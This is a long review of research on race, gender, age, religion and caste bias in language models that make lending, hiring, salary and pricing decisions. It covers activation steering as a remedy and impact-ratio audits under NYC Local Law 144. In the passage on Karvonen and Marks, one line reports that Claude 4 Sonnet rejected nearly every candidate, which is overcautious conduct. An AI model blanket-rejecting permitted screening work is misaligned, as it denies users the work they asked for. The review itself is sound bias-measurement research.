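The difference was about 1% of the size of the hidden state at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth may only reflect that hidden states get larger in later layers. Because the layer 46 difference is much longer than the layer 24 difference, it makes a larger change at the same strength.

An ordinary name swap moves the hidden state by the average difference, and that did not change approvals overall. Flipping nearly all the approvals with layer 24's own difference took a shift about 40 times as large, or roughly 40% of the hidden state's size. The experiment therefore shows that information linked to race can change decisions when someone amplifies it greatly, but not that it affects ordinary applicants.

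As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names. These flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests the effect depends on race and not just on a change of name. But the placebo differences were also much smaller, so they disturbed the model less at the same strength.

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also showed no approval gap. Steering Qwen worked best on applications with Black names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma 3, and steering Llama made its answers incoherent. These findings make it hard to interpret the one-sided result in Gemma 3 as a general hidden bias against Black applicants.

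Some instructions that never mentioned race led Gemma 3 to approve fewer applicants with Black names, so equal approvals under one prompt don't guarantee them under another.

### Steering as a remedy

Cook and Kazinnik used a similar technique to reduce bias. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "White". One pair, for example, described a man with good credit who applied for a loan. They used the differences in hidden states to calculate a direction for race at each layer, which they call a control vector. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this vector while the model processed applications from one of the two groups, and searched for the multiple that brought the two groups' rates closest together.

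On full applications with a stated race, this reduced the average absolute difference in interest rates from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 14 to 3.9 for Mistral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference fell only from 6.5 to 6.1. Across all the tests, the average reduction was about a third. In every test, some applicants still received different rates when only the racial cue changed. In one test of Mistral, the average difference nearly halved, but the number of applicants with different rates rose from 58 to 72.

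These results probably overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same applications to choose the best multiple and to measure its effect. The best direction and strength also varied between models and prompts, so a lender would have to find them again after changing either one.

A bigger obstacle is that the method alters the model's processing for only one group. A lender would need to know each applicant's race and treat the groups differently, but Bowen and colleagues point out that US lenders may not use race in underwriting. An instruction to avoid bias, by contrast, can go into every prompt. Cook and Kazinnik worry that such instructions merely mask bias inside the model, but they compare their control vectors only with the unaltered models, not with models given such an instruction.

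### Age, gender and religion

Bowen and colleagues ran the same mortgage test with other traits. GPT-4 Turbo treated Hispanic applicants worse than applicants whose race was not given, but the gap was less than half as large as the one for Black applicants. It approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and quoted them rates 17 basis points higher. Telling the model to use no bias did not significantly change the age gap. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

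Lending to a friend produced quite different results. Lerman and Dover (2025) told five models from OpenAI and Google about a friend who needed a loan to start a business, in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*. The prompts varied the friend's age, gender and religion, and the descriptions of the friend's competence, kindness and honesty. The models first discussed the friend's chances of success and then named an exact loan amount.

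All five models lent more to men than to women, by about $1,900 to $7,700. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, lent men about $5,400 more. Age had a larger effect, with 60-year-olds receiving about $10,800 to $34,700 more than 20-year-olds. Four models lent significantly more to Jewish friends than to Christian ones, by up to $13,900. GPT-5 lent Muslim friends about $6,200 less than Christian ones, and GPT-4o mini lent them about $5,000 less. The other three models showed no significant difference between Muslim and Christian friends.

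The age effect may not be a bias, because a 60-year-old is likely to have more savings and work experience than a 20-year-old. The gender and religion effects are harder to defend. The total gender and religion effects may also be larger than the estimates, because Lerman and Dover adjusted for how competent, kind and honest the models rated each friend. If a model rated women as less competent and lent them less for that reason, the adjustment would remove that part of the effect.

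About 200 people answered the same loan question, and their answers showed no significant effect of age, gender or religion. This is weak evidence that people are less biased than the models, because the human answers varied widely and were far fewer than the roughly 1,700 from each model.

*Discrimination by LLMs* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on Tamkin and colleagues' 70 yes-or-no decisions, in English and Dutch. Eleven were financial, including mortgages, loans and credit cards. In these, the probability of a yes differed between men and women by 5.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 across all 70 decisions. Differences by ethnic background were also larger in the financial decisions, at 5.3 points compared with 3.1. Overall, the models tended to favor women, younger people and African Americans. The most effective of several instructions against bias reduced the gap between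 the most and least favored groups by 27%, much less than the single sentence in the mortgage experiment did.

### Why the racial gaps differ

| Study | Models | Racial cue | Output | Result for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Eight from 2023 and 2024 | Stated race | Approval and rate | Fewer approvals in five models, higher rates in all eight |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Five open models from 2024 | Stated race or university | Mainly rate | Higher rates in all five with full applications |
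| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Name | Approval | No gap |
| *Discrimination by LLMs* | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Stated background or name | Probability of yes | Higher when stated, usually little change with names |

Some of the disagreement comes from the type of output. An interest rate can shift slightly while a yes-or-no decision stays the same, as happened with GPT-4 and both Llama 3 models in the mortgage experiment. Llama 3.1 8B showed no approval gap in one study and a rate gap of 5 basis points in another. Tripathy and Buckmann did not ask for interest rates, so Gemma 3 might still quote different rates to applicants it approves equally often.

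How race is signaled probably matters too. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, stating a person's background and gender produced differences 37% larger than suggesting them through a name. The gaps Cook and Kazinnik found also shrank when the prompt gave a university instead of stating the applicant's race. Real lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt, so tests with names are more realistic. But a weaker cue can't fully explain the equal approvals in Gemma 3, because the revised paper by Bowen and colleagues also reports racial gaps when only names or cities were used.

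The evidence on whether newer models are fairer is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's approval gap fell from 32 points to 8 between its 2023 and 2024 versions, but GPT-4 had no gap in 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo had one of 8.5 points in 2024. Gemma 3, which is newer than all of these, had equal approvals, but its test used a different cue, a different prompt and much riskier applicants, which could also explain the result.

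The results for GPT-3.5 are the hardest to reconcile. It approved far fewer Black applicants in the mortgage experiment but favored African Americans in *Discrimination by LLMs*, although both studies stated the person's race and asked for a yes or no. One possible reason is that the mortgage experiment gave the model a bare list of figures, while the other study used paragraphs of about 120 words with arguments for and against each request. The type of decision could also matter, because most of the 70 decisions in *Discrimination by LLMs* had nothing to do with lending.

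## Résumé scores when only the name changes

Hiring experiments differ even on which applicants language models favor. Some find an advantage for White men, some for women or Black applicants, and some find no difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a June 2026 study, is a good place to start because it tested fourteen models on the same question.

### Fourteen models and one yes-or-no question

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* copies a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies. It uses 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. A second test compares 48,048 pairs of male and female names.

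Each model received one profile at a time, along with the employer's name, job title, location and posting date, but no list of duties or requirements. It then answered yes or no on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. The table shows which group got a yes more often and by how many percentage points. "Unclear" means the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

| Model | Year | Yes answers in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
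|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | White +2.1 | Men +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | Black +0.4 (unclear) | Women +5.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | Black +0.6 | Women +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | Black +3.0 | Women +0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | Black +0.2 (unclear) | Women +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | Black +0.4 | 0.0 (unclear) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | Black +0.2 (unclear) | Women +0.7 |
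| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | Black +1.0 | Women +2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | Black +0.7 | Women +0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | Black +0.4 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | Black +1.0 | Women +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | Black +0.1 (unclear) | Men +0.1 (unclear) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | Black +0.7 | Women +0.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | Black +1.6 | Women +0.7 |

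GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that clearly favored White applicants and men. All thirteen later models answered yes slightly more often for Black names, although the difference was clear for only nine. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test clearly favored women. With so many models, a few small effects could be due to chance. After a correction for this, the racial gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and the gender gap for Gemma 4 were no longer statistically significant.

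In percentage points, GPT-3.5's racial gap is close to that of human employers. The study puts the gap in the Kline experiment at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2.1 points. But GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. GPT-3.5 rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names, a larger relative difference than in its approvals.

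Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest impact ratio, 0.79, with women favored over men. It selected only 25% of applicants overall, so a gap of 5.8 points means selection rates of about 28% for women and 22% for men.

Some models changed their answers often without favoring either race. GPT-oss-120b gave the two names different answers in 11.7% of pairs, but these split almost evenly, with 1,421 favoring the Black name and 1,382 the White one. Gemma 4 changed its answer in only 2.3% of pairs, yet nearly two thirds of those changes favored the Black name. The even splits could come from random variation or from reactions to particular names. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, found that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of comparisons, although the researchers had picked names that should not suggest different races.

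GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, a difference that needs explaining because the prompt and the method of writing profiles were supposedly the same. The study also reports that models favoring White names tend to favor men, and suggests that a common cause in training shifted both preferences, but this pattern depends on GPT-3.5. Among the other twelve models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about zero.

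### Women, Black men and scores out of 100

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in GPT-3.5. They generated about 361,000 entry-level résumés with randomly chosen names, work histories, education and skills, and asked the model to score each from 0 to 100. They compared average scores across different résumés instead of swapping names on the same one, relying on the large sample to balance out other differences.

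Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Averaged over both genders, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants, because Black women's 0.16-point advantage over White women partly offset Black men's disadvantage. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports racial gaps only for men and women together, so it could miss a similar difference between the genders.

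These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who passes a screening because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average drop of 0.3 points could mean that 6% of résumés fell by five points, and some of those would fall below an employer's pass mark. With a pass mark of 80, about 35% of all applicants passed. Black women passed 1.7 percentage points more often than comparable White men, White women 1.4 points more often, and Black men 1.4 points less often. This implies an impact ratio of roughly 0.91 for Black men compared with Black women.

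In the 2025 version, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and found that hiring rates differed by about 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower, according to VoxDev's summary of the research, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

Gaebler and colleagues changed the names, pronouns and other cues in real teaching applications and also found higher ratings for women. The eight models they tested generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions somewhat higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller in the two models from Mistral. In GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts or moved the job to a mostly White school district.

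Other results vary even more by model. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested models on résumés from ten fields. GPT-4o scored Asian versions 0.29 points higher than the original résumés, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them 0.36 points lower. But Llama scored the versions for all five racial groups at least 0.26 points below the originals, so most of the drop probably came from altering the résumé at all. Its scores for the five groups differed by at most 0.10 points. The main results have no margins of error, so such small differences are hard to interpret.

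A model that gives women's résumés higher scores won't necessarily suggest higher pay for women. Keita and colleagues tested five models, and all of them gave higher salary estimates for the male versions of résumés, although the male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording.

### Does model generation explain the disagreement?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that older models reproduced the racial bias in their training text, that developers' later efforts to prevent discrimination led models to favor Black applicants, and that the newest models are moving toward neutrality. This probably isn't the main explanation for the conflicting results, because even studies of the same model, GPT-3.5, disagree with each other.

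| Study of GPT-3.5 | Material and output | Gender favored | Effect of a Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Short profile, yes or no | Men | Fewer yes answers |
| An and colleagues | Invented résumé, score from 0 to 100 | Women | Higher scores for women, lower for men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real application, rating from 1 to 5 | Women | Higher ratings |

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so these studies may not have used exactly the same model. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé studies that used the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. Differences in the test can evidently change the result even with the same model.

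Newer models don't seem to be steadily more neutral. In An and colleagues' published study, most of the five models scored Black men lower, although four of the five came out in 2024. In the fourteen-model test, the two Llama models came out four months apart, but one had the largest advantage for Black names and the other had no clear gap. GLM-5.1, the newest model in that test, had the second-largest advantage for Black names.

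Differences between older and newer models could still explain part of the disagreement. All fourteen models answered the same question about the same kind of profiles, so GPT-3.5 did behave differently from the others on that test. But it was the only model from 2023, so the test can't show whether other models of that period shared its bias.

Résumé-search systems provide some evidence that chatbot training changes the direction of bias. These systems use embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers and compare them. They don't answer questions, so they lack much of the training that shapes a chatbot's behavior. In Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, such systems preferred White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. These figures count how often each group came out ahead, not by how much. The difference in task could also explain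 the result, since searching for similar text is different from judging a candidate.

The most consistent finding for chatbots is that they slightly favor women in scores and interview decisions. For race, the direction of the bias depends on the model and the test. Plausible reasons for this variation include the applicants' gender, the amount of information in the application and the choice of names. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

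### What company details did to apparently fair models

A model can also look fair in a simple test but favor one group when the prompt describes a particular employer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had models screen 111 real résumés from information technology workers, with names changed to suggest race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In the simple test, the four open models had racial gaps of at most about 2 percentage points.

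Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompt. When the company was Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points, in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gender gaps were usually smaller and favored women.

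The gaps were about as large when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which might have encouraged models to favor minority applicants. They also found gaps favoring the same groups when they used details from General Motors or from Palantir, a data analysis company.

Asking three leading commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap under the Meta description. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For this test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.

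These results are a strong reason not to rely on one short prompt. The prompts always included an instruction against discrimination, so the results don't show that company details alone cause bias. The instruction and the details together may have pushed the models too far toward Black and female applicants. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, so they were still simpler than a real hiring process.

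Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by editing the models' hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for each group and used the difference to find a direction for race or gender, as Tripathy and Buckmann did with loan applications. While the model read a résumé, they moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the groups, changing it only along that direction.

This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test of the four open models. It also worked when the only cue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented cases. Unlike Cook and Kazinnik's method for loans, it treats every applicant the same way, so an employer would not need to know anyone's race.

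The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In simple tests, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, but this doesn't show whether they still picked the right people. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

### Equal treatment or failure to judge?

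Equal results can mean that a model isn't judging the applicants, as with the loan models that approved nearly everyone. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality". Webster tested eight AI services, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for bias and the ability to judge résumés. Several that seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

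Webster also gave the services a strong, a moderate and a weak résumé, each for a different job, and every version of every service distinguished between the three levels. A model's scores may therefore reflect how impressive a career is in general but not whether it suits the job.

One of two related studies from November 2026 shows how much the answer format matters here. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India. Each basic résumé met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, and asked four open models to judge the resulting résumés in several formats.

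For a software engineering job, the MiniMax-M3 model gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it had three extra qualifications. But when the model had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted all three versions every time.

Roy and colleagues also checked whether each model gave different weights to different qualifications for each of the 14 jobs. The weights of required qualifications differed in 39 of the 56 combinations of model and job when the models gave scores, but in only 15 when they made yes-or-no decisions. For preferred qualifications, the weights differed in 27 combinations with scores and in 1 with yes-or-no decisions.

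If a yes-or-no answer can stay the same after an applicant loses three required qualifications, it can also stay the same when a name has a small effect on the model's judgment. The small gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* might therefore correspond to larger differences in scores, or to differences for applicants far from the borderline. The study also couldn't measure how well its models judged applicants, because it used invented profiles and had no correct answers to compare with.

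Roy and colleagues also tested 80 Indian names on each résumé. Half of the names had surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects because of historical discrimination. They found no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting. The lack of a significant effect on scores is more reassuring than equal yes-or-no decisions would be, because the scores did change with qualifications. But they did not run an equivalence test, so a small effect remains possible.

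The researchers did find large differences between individual names. GPT-oss-120b scored one résumé at 55 for Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected group, and 78 for Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is not. In other cases, the protected surname scored higher. Because the researchers looked for such examples after seeing thousands of scores, these cases are weak evidence about caste bias in general, but they show that individuals' scores can differ widely even when group averages are equal.

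Real hiring outcomes are another way to check whether models can judge candidates. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had nine language models score about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The models ranked a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had some skill. Candidates counted as successful if they got at least an on-site interview, so the models may partly have been predicting employers' preferences, including biased ones.

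### One résumé at a time or two side by side

Asking a model to compare two candidates can reveal a preference that separate ratings barely show. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model chose the better candidate, then chose again after Rozado swapped the names. Across 70 occupations, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women.

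When the same models rated each résumé alone from 1 to 10, they rated women only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no individual model showed a clear difference. If the models had chosen whichever résumé they would have rated higher, a gap of this size would have led them to choose women only about 53% of the time.

Ties may help explain why scores and forced choices give different results. Two similar résumés may both get an 8, but a model forced to choose between them has to break the tie, and a gender preference can then decide the outcome. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for which gender, the preference for women disappeared.

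A candidate's place in the prompt mattered more than gender. The models picked the first résumé 63.5% of the time. Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference in their four models, which picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. An employer who uses a model to compare résumés should at least run each comparison in both orders.

Not every comparison favors women. In Wen and colleagues' ranking test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put men first in about 89% of pairs, but the men's and women's résumés came from different originals, so differences between the résumés might explain the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found no meaningful effect of names across several formats in their hiring experiment.

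The preference for women in Rozado's pairs may also depend on whether being chosen helps or harms the person. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people for good outcomes, such as promotions and mortgages. The models chose women 56.4% of the time when the prompt stated gender, and 54.1% when only the name suggested it. For bad outcomes, such as layoffs and evictions, they chose men 51.3% of the time. Most models showed no clear ethnic preference in either case.

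### From a small score gap to a larger selection gap

The harm from a score gap depends on how many applicants the employer selects. Suppose two groups of 10,000 applicants each have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but one group's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher. If the employer selects the applicants with the highest scores, the results are as follows.

| Share of all applicants selected | Selected from higher-scoring group | Selected from lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
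|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 5,199 | 4,801 | 0.92 |
| Top 25% | 2,659 | 2,341 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 1,088 | 912 | 0.84 |
| Top 1% | 113 | 87 | 0.77 |

These figures come from setting the overall average at zero, which makes the two groups' averages +0.05 and −0.05. The share of a group above a cutoff *c* is 1 − Φ(*c* − *m*), where *m* is the group's average and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. For the top 10%, the cutoff is about 1.28 standard deviations above the overall average. Scores become rarer so quickly at that end of the curve that a small shift in a group's average changes the number above the cutoff by a large proportion.

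As selection becomes stricter, fewer people are affected, but the relative disadvantage for a person in the lower-scoring group grows. The number of people selected from the two groups differs by 398 when the employer takes half of all applicants and by 26 when it takes 1%.

Real model scores are coarser than this. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the original teaching applications, 23% received the top rating of 5. A school that wanted only the top 10% would need another way to choose among those applicants. Asking a model to compare the tied candidates in pairs could bring back the kind of preference that Rozado found.

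New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent bias audit of automated tools that score or recommend job applicants, and to publish the impact ratios. These ratios compare groups' selection rates if the tool selects applicants, or the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median if the tool gives scores.

Using the median makes tools easier to compare, but it can understate the effect of a score gap for competitive jobs. In the example above, the published ratio would be 0.92 even if the employer interviewed only the top 1%, for whom the actual ratio is 0.77. A score gap of 0.28 standard deviations would give a ratio of 0.80 at the median but only 0.61 among the top 10%.

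Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. The usual benchmark is 0.80, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require employers to act on a disparity and largely lets them decide whether it covers them. Only nineteen bias audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

Anzenberg and colleagues calculated ratios from the share of each racial group above the median, and the lowest ratio for each language model ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. They had removed names and other personal details from the résumés, so the gaps between groups could come from differences in the records, and even a low ratio would not show that a model reacts to race. A low ratio also did not necessarily mean a large gap between Black and White applicants. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.77, compared Native American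 with Asian applicants, while its rates for Black and White applicants, 65.9% and 68.5%, give a ratio of 0.96.

Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software company Eightfold, report that the company's own model had a better racial ratio, 0.96, and more accurate rankings. They measured accuracy by employers' decisions, so the comparison would favor Eightfold's model if those employers saw its scores before deciding whom to interview.

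## Salaries, prices and insurance payments in dollars

A gap between groups in the dollar amounts a model gives is easier to interpret than a gap in scores, because the effect of a score gap depends on the employer's pass mark. In *What's in a Name?*, first released in 2024, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 and five other models for advice about a named person. The questions included how much to offer that person for a bicycle, car or house, what starting salary to propose, and how likely the person was to win an election.

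Each of the 14 questions came in three versions. The simplest included little more than the name, another added a description, such as a car's make, model and year, and the most detailed also included a number, such as the car's value in Kelley Blue Book, a US price guide. Salinas and colleagues ran each of the 42 versions 100 times with each of 40 names, which produced 168,000 replies from GPT-4.

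The table shows how much less GPT-4 suggested for Black names than for White names, or for women's names than for men's. Negative numbers mean it suggested more for the Black or women's names.

| Question | Name only | With description | With description and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, Black and White sellers | $80 (52%) | $4 (1%) | $0 |
| Car, Black and White sellers | $2,308 (12%) | $24 (0.3%) | $146 (1%) |
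| House, Black and White sellers | −$3,152 (−1%) | $26,818 (9%) | $263 (0.1%) |
| House, women and men selling | $44,163 (12%) | −$11,167 (−4%) | $37 (under 0.1%) |
| Lawyer's salary, women and men | $3,638 (4%) | $5,235 (7%) | −$605 (−0.5%) |

When the prompt named the seller but didn't describe the bicycle, GPT-4 apparently assumed that Black sellers owned much cheaper ones. Adding a description removed nearly all of the racial gap in price. But describing the house created a racial gap that had not clearly existed before, and reversed the gender gap. In some replies, GPT-4 wrote that it assumed the White seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood. Stating how much experience a lawyer had widened the gender gap.

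Adding a number brought every gap in the table to about 1% or less. However, the racial gap in car offers was larger with the Blue Book value than with the description alone, and the 95% intervals for the two groups' average offers did not overlap.

When given only a name, GPT-4 proposed salaries about $1,300 higher for Black software developers than for White ones, so salaries also were not consistently lower for Black candidates.

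### Why a reference number helps, and when it doesn't

Models' answers tend to stay close to numbers in the prompt, which is known as anchoring. This is an error when the number is irrelevant, but a buyer should consider a car's market value.

The number seems to have reduced the effect of a person's name mainly by leaving GPT-4 little to judge. Its average offers were about 80% of the stated value for bicycles and cars and 90% for houses, which suggests that it mostly applied a standard discount. In the sports questions, when the most detailed prompt put similar players between 40th and 50th, GPT-4 gave every athlete the same rank.

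Adding a number to the prompt may not reduce bias if the number needs more interpretation. When GPT-4 estimated a city council candidate's chances of winning, Black and White candidates both averaged 43% in the two versions of the prompt without a number. When the prompt said that the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages were 45% for Black candidates and 52% for White ones. Campaign funds don't translate directly into a chance of winning, so GPT-4 still had to estimate how much the money improved the candidate's chances.

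A reference number can also carry an earlier bias into the new estimate. In the salary questions, this number was the candidate's previous pay, which was the same for everyone applying for a given job. GPT-4 offered about $129,000 to lawyers who had earned $128,000, nearly twice what it offered without that information. If a woman's last employer had underpaid her, an offer so close to her old salary would probably underpay her too. Partly for this reason, California and several other US states restrict employers from asking about past pay. A market rate for the job would be a safer reference number.

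Providing a price also reduced bias less in the newer GPT-4o. Given only a description, it offered Black sellers $11,106 (2.6%) less for a house. Adding a price from the property website Zillow cut the gap to $1,917 (0.4%).

### Women preferred for the job but offered less

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to choose whom to hire from lists of eight first names, one man's and one woman's from each of four racial groups. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names more often than any other group's in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

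Nghiem and colleagues then asked the models for a salary for one candidate at a time. They used 320 names and 28 occupations, and attached the same biographies to every name. Almost all the statistically significant gaps favored men, with exceptions in the occupations of DJ, model and rapper. GPT-3.5 offered White women less than White men in 19 occupations and more in none. Both language models offered Black men more than White men in 16 occupations.

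The gender gaps were small, at most 1.8%. The significant gaps averaged 0.73% in GPT-3.5 and 1.17% in Llama 3, or $730 and $1,170 on a salary of $100,000.

Across the 16 occupations with suitable US pay data, the average gap rose from 0.14% to 0.40% in GPT-3.5 and from 0.42% to 1.01% in Llama 3 when the prompt included a biography. Llama 3's significant gaps were larger on average without biographies, at 3.75%, but that test used only a twentieth as many replies, so smaller gaps were less likely to reach significance and enter the average. As with the houses and lawyers, more detail about a case did not reliably make the amounts more equal.

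Forced choices can magnify a slight preference, as in Rozado's pairs of résumés, but that doesn't explain why the preference changed direction when the question was about pay. The models may have drawn on different patterns in their training text for the two questions. Men actually earn more in 13 of those 16 occupations, and the gap between men's and women's median earnings averages 13%, far more than the gap in either model's offers. Nghiem and colleagues suspect that the training meant to make models behave acceptably also plays a part, but they did not test this.

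### Salary advice from newer models

More recent models also name lower salaries for women. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested the advice models give people preparing for a salary negotiation. The imagined users were 35 or 45 years old and worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants.

In the first experiment, the user stated their gender and asked an open question, modeled on questions professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. Across 6,000 replies, stating a male gender raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408 (95% interval $2,097 to $2,720). Men received higher recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation.

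The second experiment signaled gender only through first names and matching pronouns, and sent 20,000 requests to each of four models. Born and colleagues had preregistered their predictions. All four models recommended more money for men. The table shows the gaps as percentages of $150,000, a salary chosen for illustration.

| Model | Extra salary recommended for men | Share of a $150,000 salary |
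|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (average of the two) | About $2,900 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15,915 | 10.6% |
| All four combined | $5,820 | 3.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini can be estimated from the others because each model received the same number of requests, so the combined gap should be close to the average of the four separate gaps. The $2,408 gap from the first experiment would be 1.6% of the same illustrative salary.

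Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for about two thirds of the combined gap, so the $5,820 average describes none of the four models well. Born and colleagues also put more weight on the gaps' consistent direction than on their average size. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of each model's recommendations.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear bias against women in their interview decisions. A company that tested only those decisions would have no reason to expect the models to recommend lower salaries for women. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* also reports marked differences in salary advice.

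The models' advice to men and women also differed in other ways that could affect pay. All four models gave men a wider negotiating range. Claude's was 13% wider for men ($60,596) than for women ($53,704). When ranking 25 terms to negotiate, the models ranked company shares, relocation support and severance pay higher for men, and remote work and parental leave higher for women, although the prompts contained nothing about children or family plans.

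Born and colleagues consider whether the models were predicting what women and men typically want. That could make some of the advice on working hours useful to the average user, but it is a poor reason to suggest a lower salary to someone who has expressed no such preference. The experiments don't show how much money anyone would lose, since users might ignore the advice or bargain away the difference. All the names in the experiments were typical of White Americans.

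### Freelance rates by gender, age and country

None of the eight models tested in *When AI Sets Wages* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) showed a significant gender gap in the hourly rates they suggested for 60,000 real freelancers, including accountants, programmers and graphic designers. The researchers removed existing signs of gender and added a sentence with a man's or a woman's name.

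GPT-4o suggested equal rates even though it could distinguish women's names from men's. When told that women charged much more for this work and firmly instructed to set higher rates for them, it suggested 22% more for women. With the reverse instruction, it suggested 20% more for men. A milder instruction to adjust the rate for gender, with no direction specified, had no clear effect.

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended higher pay for men in the negotiation experiment but not in the freelancer one, so the result must depend on the task as well as the model. The freelancer profiles described each person's services and skills, while the negotiation prompts deliberately gave little information about the user. That could explain the difference, but Nghiem and colleagues found gaps even with full biographies. Cohen and colleagues used only one male and one female name per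 country, so their result may not hold for other names.

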